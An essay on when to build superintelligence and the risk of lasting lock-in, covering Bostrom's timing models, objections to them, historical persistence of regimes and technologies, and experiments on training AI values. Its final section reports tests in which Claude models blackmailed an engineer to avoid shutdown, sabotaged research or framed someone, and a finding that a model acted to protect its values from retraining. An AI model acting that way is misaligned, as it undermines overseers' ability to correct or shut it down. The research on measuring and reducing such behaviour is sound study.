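*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes a "person-affecting" standpoint, counting only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom's earlier *Astronomical Waste* counted everyone who might ever live. The 2026 paper also sets aside what Bostrom calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

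About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures for most of what kills them. Some critics compare building it to Russian roulette, which a person can safely refuse to play. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a heart disease that will kill the patient if left untreated.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

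(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. A smaller benefit would lower the threshold. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

### How long to wait for safety

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, people die at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one, while safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at a constant rate k. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens once the risk has fallen to

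P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, k is about 0.105 and P is about 19%. At that level of risk, another year of work would cut the risk of catastrophe by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die before they could benefit. Someone who starts with a risk of 50% should wait about nine years to reach this level, while someone who starts at 5% should launch at once.

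| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 31 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

A reader who rebuilt the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found an error, and 31 years is the corrected figure. Waiting is pointless if safety never improves and can be short if safety improves quickly, so the longest waits occur when the rate of improvement is between these extremes.

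The person-affecting standpoint has a large effect on these results. Someone who cared only about whether humanity survives could use the same formula, but replace m₀ with the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI and set m₁ to zero. If that yearly risk were 0.1%, they should delay the launch until the risk of catastrophe had fallen to about 1%. If the risk of catastrophe started at 50%, this would take about 38 years instead of nine. Bostrom left the analysis from this impersonal standpoint for future work.

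Other changes to the model matter less. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3 if people value each year of life 3% less than the year before it. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Adding a typical degree of risk aversion, taken from research in health economics, raises it to 8.4 years, when the chance of catastrophe is still 21%.

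### Reaching AGI quickly, then pausing

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety work after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers will be able to test the real system and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow later as they run out of easy improvements.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, the yearly rate jumps to 70% for just under four months, drops to 25% for a year, and then falls to 5% and later 2%. For a starting risk of 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends, and the risk at launch is about 20%.

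If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan in this scenario would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be higher, at about 26%, because researchers would have five fewer years for safety work before AGI. But about 12% of people now alive would die during a five-year wait. This is why Bostrom advises moving quickly to AGI and slowing down before full deployment.

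Testing AI systems before launch could work better than pausing for a fixed time. Bostrom models a series of tests that dangerous systems are more likely to fail, where the decision-maker can launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

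People who are old, ill or poor have more reason to hurry, because they have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a later one. Bostrom thinks the best launch date is probably earlier still if society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of fairness recommend.

### Where lock-in would enter the models

None of these models includes lock-in. A launch either kills everyone or gives everyone a longer life, and no outcome leaves people alive under a ruler they can't remove. Misuse of AI appears only as a higher death rate before the launch. In one version, Bostrom doubles the rate to 1/20 a year to allow for dangers such as new bioweapons, drone swarms or war, which makes the best pauses somewhat shorter.

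The simplest model's result depends heavily on how widely the benefits are shared. A commenter discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online asked why everyone should expect a longer life when a small elite might keep the treatments. If only 1% of people received them, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 53.6 years. Launching would then raise the average only if the risk of catastrophe were below about 25%, compared with 97% in the original model.

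Another commenter objected that AI could make people's lives worse than death, for example if the powerful aligned it with themselves and forced everyone else into permanent servitude. In the simplest model, this possibility changes the threshold surprisingly little until such outcomes become almost as likely as good ones. If a successful launch had a 40% chance of giving people 1,400 years that were as bad as ordinary life is good, the threshold would still be 86%. At 50%, no launch would be worthwhile. The threshold stays high because 1,400 years is so long that even a modest surplus of good outcomes over bad ones outweighs the 40 years people already have.

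The best time to launch also depends on whether lock-in could happen during the wait. During the pause that Bostrom recommends, AGI exists but only a few people can use it, and Davidson and colleagues consider such exclusive access a risk factor for coups. Suppose each year of waiting carried a 10% chance of a coup as bad as everyone dying. In the model where safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the highest risk at which people should launch would rise from 19% to 54%. Someone who faced a 50% risk would therefore launch at once instead of waiting nine years.

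If the main danger came from deploying AGI before legislators had made rules for its use, waiting would instead reduce the risk of lock-in, just as it reduces the risk of an accident. A pause before AGI exists would give legislators time to make those rules without putting AGI in the hands of a few people. A later pause comes out better in Bostrom's models because they include what researchers learn about safety, but not what someone might do with the system in the meantime.

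### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom discusses political dangers in prose, mostly as side effects of pausing. An early pause might achieve so little that people refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Research could move to less careful countries or into secret programmes. If a government exempted national security, the military might take over development, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup.

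Enforcing a pause could also cause lock-in. Bostrom warns that a strong system of control could push the world towards totalitarianism, and that a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban. This could happen without a law making the ban permanent, because those in power might always be healthy enough to wait, and each new group of leaders could postpone the launch for the same reasons as the last. Competition would probably prevent this unless a single dominant actor or an international body controlled the timing.

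Another danger is that chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody trains new models. When the pause ends, developers could use all these improvements at once, and AI would advance more suddenly than if they had never stopped.

These risks depend on who pauses. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer, which would use its lead for safety work, relatively attractive because no new authority has to enforce it and it ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that this lead is only a few months, so the leader could not pause alone for the 1.3 years in his scenario without falling behind. A longer pause would need a government or an international agreement, which would bring back many of the political risks.

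One commenter replied that several of these dangers apply to failed pauses, in which development continues elsewhere. The commenter also noted that governments already control nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons without having created a global dictatorship. That is a fair answer to the claim that enforcement leads to tyranny, though AI may be harder to control than uranium if developers need less and less hardware to build dangerous systems. Bostrom gives no probabilities for the harms he lists and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

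### The objections of Häggström and others

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who had long admired Bostrom's work on existential risk, accuses him of preparing an excuse in advance. If anyone objects to the conclusion, which Häggström considers reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one ethical standpoint implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leave the interests of future generations for later, and he fears that policymakers will take the analysis literally.

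Häggström also objects that the models measure well-being and mostly ignore what people want. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives, but argues that the wish to protect grandchildren by waiting roughly balances the wish to save grandparents by hurrying. Häggström cares about people who don't exist yet, a concern the calculation leaves out. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

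Bostrom also does not discuss consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's comparison with surgery makes this omission more noticeable, because doctors normally need a patient's permission to operate.

Other readers raised similar objections in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and Bostrom replied to several. He wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting standpoint as the whole of ethics, but that its implications are worth knowing because it might be one of the views in a "moral parliament", in which a person unsure about ethics gives some weight to several theories. He answered the question of who should decide by saying that a patient makes the final choice about surgery but can still benefit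 from an analysis of the risks.

Bostrom also argued that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy. The critic's argument is stronger, because a small concern for future people is enough to change the results.

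Another reader calculated what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best launch date moves from eight months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk of catastrophe at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. If people gave up half their life expectancy, every launch in the basic timing model would be at least 28 years away.

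The same reader noticed that the simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would find a plan to kill 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest monstrous, even though it would leave survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that 97% is the level of risk below which life expectancy rises, not an acceptable level of risk. He added that there may be moral reasons to distinguish deliberately killing people from allowing technology to progress.

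Some readers asked why the main models ignore other ways to extend life. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause in the five-year scenario would increase from 1.3 to 6.3 years if medicine reduced deaths before the launch to the level Bostrom expects afterwards. Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing would justify more patience, but didn't estimate how likely such progress was. He suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this research, and saw this as another reason to pause as late as possible.

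### Whether waiting would bring learning

Option value depends on people learning something useful before they have to choose. In Arrow and Fisher's case, the owner of the land can learn while leaving it untouched. With AI, people may have to build a system before they can learn much about it, which favours going ahead. But people can't find out whether their society's values are right by testing whether a system is dangerous. They would have to work that out through argument and experience, perhaps with help from AI.

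The earlier example assumed that learning always succeeds. If it succeeded only half the time on the fast path, and the society otherwise committed without knowing, separation would be worth at most 0.95 × (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20) = 38. A safe, slow path on which people always learned would still be worth 48, so it would be better even if fast development carried no risk of lock-in. But people might learn more with superintelligent advisers. If learning always succeeded on the fast path and only half the time on the slow one, the slow path would be worth 32, and the risk of lock-in on the fast path would have to exceed 68% before slowing down was better.

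*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years to show how little time people might have to think. In that version, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum from the Soviet leader. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

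MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the same century at its actual speed while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Superintelligent advisers could make up for part of this. A common view is that people need to prepare only for alignment, because aligned superintelligence could solve all other problems and misaligned superintelligence would make them irrelevant. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand today may achieve little if AI will soon do it far better, and most preparation for nanotechnology or technology that reshapes people's preferences can probably wait too.

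Other problems will arrive before AI can help with them. People could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or a company, and a later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power if those people controlled it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before a takeover by AI itself, since AI could seize power more easily with the help of people who are already powerful. AI could also damage public debate before AI is good enough to repair it.

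Some opportunities will also disappear before superintelligence arrives. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last major space agreement had lasted almost 60 years with little change. Treaties can take years to negotiate even with excellent advice. The politicians and chief executives in office when superintelligence arrives may also stay there throughout the most important decisions.

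Agreements to share power have the clearest deadline. Before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. Similarly, almost everyone within a country might now support rules against one person taking complete control. People who later came to expect power for themselves would have a reason to oppose those rules.

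These arguments rest on incentives and timetables, and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't estimate how often early preparation would succeed. They do suggest that the risk of lock-in varies by decision. A mistaken research priority in medicine is easy to correct later, but a mistake about who controls the first superintelligence may be permanent.

Separation could also work for some decisions but not others. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a while, so that people can use superintelligence to think about how to divide the stars. This would keep that choice open without delaying medical research, but countries would have to reach the agreement before one of them became strong enough to ignore it.

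Even with good AI advisers, leaders might not learn. Officials may be slow to trust AI, procurement and privacy rules may keep them from using it, and they may follow only the advice they already find appealing. Advisers that flatter their users would make this worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend deciding early how AI advisers should behave and who should have access to them.

One of their suggestions for gaining time is to start the intelligence explosion earlier. Faster progress in algorithms now would leave less room for software to improve later, so AI progress might be slower at its peak, giving people longer to use good AI advice before the hardest decisions. This agrees with Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly, though for a different reason. But an earlier start would also leave less time to negotiate the agreements that countries need to make before anyone knows who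 will win.

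## What history shows about lasting power and technology

Every calculation about when to wait needs an estimate of the risk of lock-in, and past regimes and technologies are the only observed cases. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, the Soviet Union 69 and the Aztec empire about a century, which seems reassuring. But in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill warns against assuming that this turnover will continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. The risk depends largely on why past regimes fell and whether AI would remove those causes.

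### Why regimes have fallen

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* lists four sources of past instability: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal revolt. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use this list, which they don't claim is complete, to argue that past instability is only weak evidence against future stability.

Foreign pressure can unsettle a regime without an invasion. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Such pressure would end if one government ruled the world. AI could help a country achieve that, but the pressure would continue as long as several strong countries remained.

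New technology might stop destabilising regimes even before everything important has been invented. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it would be enough for one coalition to be dominant and have as many loyal AI systems as it wants. They find it implausible that an invention would then favour a powerless group's values strongly enough for the group to overtake the coalition. Until then, faster AI progress would add to the instability by bringing more inventions each year.

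Recent cases suggest that replacing soldiers and police with obedient AI would make a ruler much harder to overthrow by revolt. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) examines how long-serving dictators left office. In Uzbekistan, the security services carried out Islam Karimov's violent response to protests in Andijan in 2005, and he ruled until he died. In Burkina Faso, police and soldiers joined in protests against Blaise Compaoré's government in 2011, and he resigned amid mass protests three years later. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz observe that when large crowds take to the streets, the security forces usually decide the outcome by refusing to protect the leader or by removing him. A ruler with AI forces would be much closer to Karimov's position than to Compaoré's.

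### Whether it matters that dictators die

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession was the main weakness of totalitarian governments, which try to remake human nature as well as keep power. The Soviet Union and Maoist China were most secure when they performed worst, under Stalin and Mao, who kept power while millions starved. Change came from successors such as Nikita Khrushchev, who released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping, who in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms ended in the collapse of the Soviet Union, which Caplan thinks the party leadership could have avoided by considering only hardliners for leader.

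Free neighbours made succession more dangerous for these regimes. Senior officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A country can cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then stops learning from others and eventually becomes too weak to defend itself. Caplan therefore worries most about a world government, because a totalitarian elite in charge of one would have no rival to envy or fall behind. If AI did a closed country's research, the country might also keep up with its rivals without exposing its officials to foreign ideas.

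Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. The figure falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25% if only one is left. Cheap genetic screening for personality changes it much less, to 3% if parents decide how to use it and 10% if governments regulate it extensively. Caplan admits these are guesses, but they depend far more on how many governments there are than on what technology they have.

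Caplan also thought there was an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had found a way to stop ageing. Sandberg disagreed in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. Drawing on databases of political leaders, he estimated that stopping ageing would add four years to an authoritarian leader's rule, which lasts about 12 years on average. These leaders' risk of losing power starts high, falls as they get rid of competitors, and later rises slowly, partly because of age. Most lose power to the people around them.

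This average does not show what happens to the rulers who last longest. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied non-monarch autocrats in power between 1992 and 2019. Among those who ruled for at least 20 years, death in office was the most common way to leave, at 31%, followed by protests at 24%. Coups removed only 10%. Among long-serving rulers who had concentrated power in themselves and were at least 65, half died in office.

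A rough calculation from these figures suggests that ending ageing would lengthen the first group's remaining rule by about 45% and double the second group's. It assumes that each way of losing power has a constant yearly chance and that ageing causes every death in office. Most dictators would gain little, as Sandberg found, but the most entrenched would gain a lot. Even they would still face protests, civil wars and coups, so longer lives alone would not make anyone's rule permanent.

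Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He considers medical progress and better methods of holding on to power as possible explanations.

A dictator's death in office rarely ends the regime. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012. According to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), the regime was still intact a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit. Good Authority reports that 76% of regimes were still intact five years after the dictator's death. Part of the difference between deaths and other exits is because a ruler who stays until death probably had loyal followers to begin with.

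These results may not contradict Caplan, because a regime counts as intact even if it uses its power differently, as the communist parties did after Stalin and Mao. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, especially one who ruled for 20 years or more. For value lock-in, such changes in policy matter more than whether the same party stays in office. A ruler who could hand power to an AI copy of himself would prevent them, even if he died at the usual age.

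### Lock-in through many small choices

The best-known example of technological lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to a typewriter whose inventor rearranged the keys to stop the metal typebars from jamming. Remington began producing the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival machines soon appeared that had no typebars to jam. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these machines began offering QWERTY too.

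David attributed QWERTY's persistence to three conditions. First, the keyboard had to match what typists had learned. Second, the layout became more useful as it spread. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and employers bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Third, retraining typists was expensive, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists, which was cheaper. Nobody had designed this system as a whole. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the same process in railways. New lines nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when engineers preferred another.

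*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models such cases mathematically. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns.

Suppose people value their favourite of two technologies 10 points more than the other, and each earlier adopter adds one point to a technology's value. Everyone follows their own taste until one technology is 11 adopters ahead. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, every newcomer after that chooses the leader regardless of taste. Until then, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, like a coin toss. One technology is certain to get 11 ahead eventually, after an average of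 121 adopters.

A better technology can lose this race. If everyone valued A four points more than before, A would need a lead of 7 to win and B would need a lead of 15, but B would still win about 32% of the time. Arthur adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily reverse such an outcome, and that people's expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis questioned whether QWERTY was a case of this kind in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). David had relied on evidence that a layout patented by August Dvorak in 1932 was much faster, including US Navy experiments in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the Navy had compared its groups of typists unfairly and that Dvorak had probably been involved in the experiments. In a 1956 government study, typists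 who switched to Dvorak needed more than 25 days to regain their old speed, and then improved more slowly than typists given extra training on QWERTY. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, also found that the various QWERTY layouts were efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

People disagree about whether QWERTY is a bad keyboard layout, but both sides accept that it took over through separate decisions by typists, employers and manufacturers. It is therefore still an example of lock-in that nobody planned. But QWERTY may have lasted because keeping it did so little harm. If so, the example is less worrying, because it is weak evidence of whether people would put up with an arrangement that seriously harmed them.

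AI could make some technical lock-in easier to escape. Typists have to retrain to switch keyboard layouts, while an AI that can rewrite software or learn a new format in minutes does not face the same obstacle. Political lock-in is different because people who benefit from an arrangement may use force to stop others from abandoning it.

### Effects that last for centuries

People have sometimes permanently eliminated a set of beliefs without advanced technology. One of MacAskill's examples is the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Enforcing a belief has been harder than eliminating one. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but within a few years her successor, Elizabeth I, had outlawed the Mass.

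Economists have tried to measure how long the effects of old institutions last. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Melissa Dell studied the forced labour system that Spain imposed in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 communities had to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared districts just inside the system's boundary with similar districts just outside it. Almost two centuries after the system ended, households inside the boundary consumed about 25% less, and stunted growth among children was about six percentage points more common. Dell traced these differences partly to land ownership, schooling and roads.

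Attitudes may last even longer. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared German towns that had attacked their Jewish residents during the Black Death with towns that had not. The towns with medieval pogroms were more likely to see violence against Jews in the 1920s and gave more votes to the Nazi Party. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. This fits Caplan's view that contact with outsiders makes old beliefs harder to maintain.

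Morgan Kelly raised a statistical objection to this kind of research in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in many ways, so a thousand villages may contain much less information than a thousand independent observations. If the villages formed 50 clusters of 20 identical villages, an analysis that treated every village as independent would make the result look about 4.5 times as strong, relative to its margin of error, as it really is. An effect that seemed overwhelming in such an analysis could easily be due to chance.

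Kelly tested 27 studies from leading journals by replacing the historical factor with meaningless artificial data that varied smoothly across the map. In most of the studies, the artificial data often explained the modern outcome better than the historical factor did. Comparing close neighbours, as Dell did, rules out many other explanations, but this check is still needed.

Even if the results are sound, they show something weaker than lock-in. A 25% difference in consumption between neighbouring districts is large, but a government could reduce it by building roads and schools. The studies suggest that an institution can affect people long after anyone stops enforcing it, even if its founders didn't intend this.

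### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested its first bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted it to use this advantage to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. In 1946 the American government instead offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled all dangerous atomic work, but the Soviet Union refused. In 1948, still without a bomb, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and the Americans and their allies supplied the city by air for almost a year.

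The United States did not turn its early lead in atomic weapons into permanent rule, so a large technical lead doesn't automatically bring lasting power. But this lead was less decisive than it looks. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender. Governing a defeated country would also have required troops, but American forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and voters had wanted the soldiers home.

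American officials also thought they had more time. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Soviet spies had supplied information about the American design, and Caplan notes that Stalin got his bomb remarkably quickly by making it the economy's top priority.

AI might weaken several of these restraints. Whoever led in AI could copy their best system as many times as their chips allowed, without spending years building a stockpile. AI police and drones could occupy territory in place of soldiers, which would remove the pressure from families to bring troops home. AI could also help its owners build better AI and extend their lead, whereas having one nuclear bomb did little to speed up building the next.

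It is less clear whether rivals would catch up as quickly. Caplan doubted that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep it to itself long enough to reorder world politics, because modern communications spread discoveries so fast. If AI made research ten times faster, rivals could do four years of work in about five months. That would shorten both the time the leader has to exploit its monopoly and the time everyone else has to organise against it.

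AI would have the least effect on a government's reluctance to start a war of conquest. That reluctance depends on which government has the lead, and the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 provides no evidence about what Stalin would have done with the same monopoly.

### The dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma with most new technologies. At first, people can change them easily but don't know enough about their effects to decide what to change. By the time they know, society has adapted to the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The QWERTY keyboard is an example of both problems. Replacing the layout would have cost little in 1881, but touch typing, which later made it hard to replace, only appeared at the end of that decade.

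Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem and advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. Thomas Jefferson's proposal that laws expire after a fixed time follows the same principle.

Speed makes the dilemma worse when a technology becomes entrenched after a set number of adopters but its harms take a set time to appear. In the first example of Arthur's model, one technology takes over after 121 adopters on average. If one adopter arrives each month, this takes about ten years, so people would usually discover a harm that appears after five years while they could still switch. If one arrives each day, it takes four months, and nobody would discover the harm in time, even though the worse technology is no more likely to win.

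Speed can have this effect even when the AI is simple. A system that spreads to every school or court within a year could become entrenched before anyone knew how it affected pupils or defendants. Some harms appear sooner when adoption is faster, because more users run into them. Others, such as any harm to children from growing up with AI companions, take years to appear however fast adoption is. Slower adoption would help most with these, and governments could slow it by limiting early use to a few places, without slowing AI research.

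### Gaps in the record

Researchers tend to study things because they lasted. Economists study QWERTY because people still use it, and few write about the many standards and customs that disappeared. This makes persistence look more common than it is. With governments, the sample can make persistence look rarer than it is, because people remember the empires that fell and nobody yet knows how long the regimes now in power will last.

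The most dangerous rulers would also be hard to detect. Suppose two dictators in every hundred could hold power for a thousand years if they didn't age. That would be about four of the 181 leaders Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied, and data that end in 2019 would not be enough to tell them apart from other dictators still in office that year.

The largest gap in the historical evidence is that no past regime had AGI. Every ruler so far has needed people to carry out orders and eventually to succeed them, and some of those people changed their minds. History can show how much this mattered, but finding out whether AI systems would be any less likely to change their minds requires testing them.

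## Experiments on AI values and influence

Developers already try to give AI models particular values, and several teams have measured how well this training works and how easily later training changes those values. Other researchers have tested how AI affects people's opinions, which could become fixed even if no model's values did, because people who rely on the same few models may come to think alike.

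### How reliably training sets values

In tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models. They tracked how often a model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

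The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI facing a similar temptation and resisting it, which reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and roughly three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1%. The researchers matched the 1% rate with one twenty-eighth as much text by training the model on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

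Training on advice also improved the model's behaviour in a separate automated audit, while training on cases like the test did not. In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI characters behaving well. The stories didn't target blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

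Some training therefore carries over to very different situations. But seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues described the best of many methods they tried. Their results also depended heavily on details. In the advice experiment, Claude rewrote each example answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe.

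It is also hard to check whether the training has worked. Kutasov and colleagues can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test, and they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models at one company. People can look for hidden problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

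Anyone who wanted to make a set of values permanent would need much more reliable training methods than today's, which makes deliberate value lock-in less likely for now. But values nobody chose could still become fixed by accident. In an interview with Qureshi, Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, explained that training a model on one bad habit can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, and that stronger models are more vulnerable to this. His leading explanation is that the training sometimes changes which character the model plays. A developer trying to adjust one behaviour could therefore change a model's values without noticing.

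Such an accident would matter in the long run only if it survived in later models, which could happen through training data that AI writes. Claude drafted and rewrote the advice examples that Kutasov and colleagues used to train Claude, so one model's judgment helped to form another's. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4 for this because Claude Opus 4 was more prone to misconduct. That precaution works only against faults people have already found.

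### Whether trained values resist change

The improvements reported in *Teaching Claude Why* lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. This is weaker evidence of durability than it seems, because that stage rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed the model in the same direction as the earlier training. A harder test would reward a model for acting against the values it had learned.

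Early training can also affect what a model learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models should behave, after general training but before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values depending on which documents they had been trained on, which is a small-scale example of path dependence. A company that built on somebody else's model might choose its own data carefully and still get unexpected values because of an earlier training step it didn't know about.

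*Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* recounts a finding from December 2024 that a Claude model sometimes acted in ways that would protect its values from retraining.

Other experiments suggest that developers can change a model quite easily when they know what is wrong with it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents that searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them in runs of about 30 minutes on a single chip. The agents worked on ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Their best methods significantly reduced each fault and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents did better than 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

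The agents had public tests that measured each fault, so their success is weak evidence about values that nobody knows how to measure. But it suggests that alignment research might speed up along with the rest of AI development, at least for faults that people can already detect. Evans's warning implies that values are easy to disturb, since a small amount of narrow training can undo a model's good behaviour.

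A model's present values are not permanent in themselves, because whoever controls its files can usually retrain it. Everyone else has to accept the model as it is, much as people would have to under MacAskill's imagined AI copies of Stalin. Whether a model's values last will depend partly on whether the people who can change them want to, which the experiments on training do not test.

### People and models learning from each other

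Opinions might also become fixed without anyone controlling the process. People ask a model for its view, developers train the next model on what people write, and people then hear their own beliefs back and mistake them for independent confirmation. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) predicts that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change.

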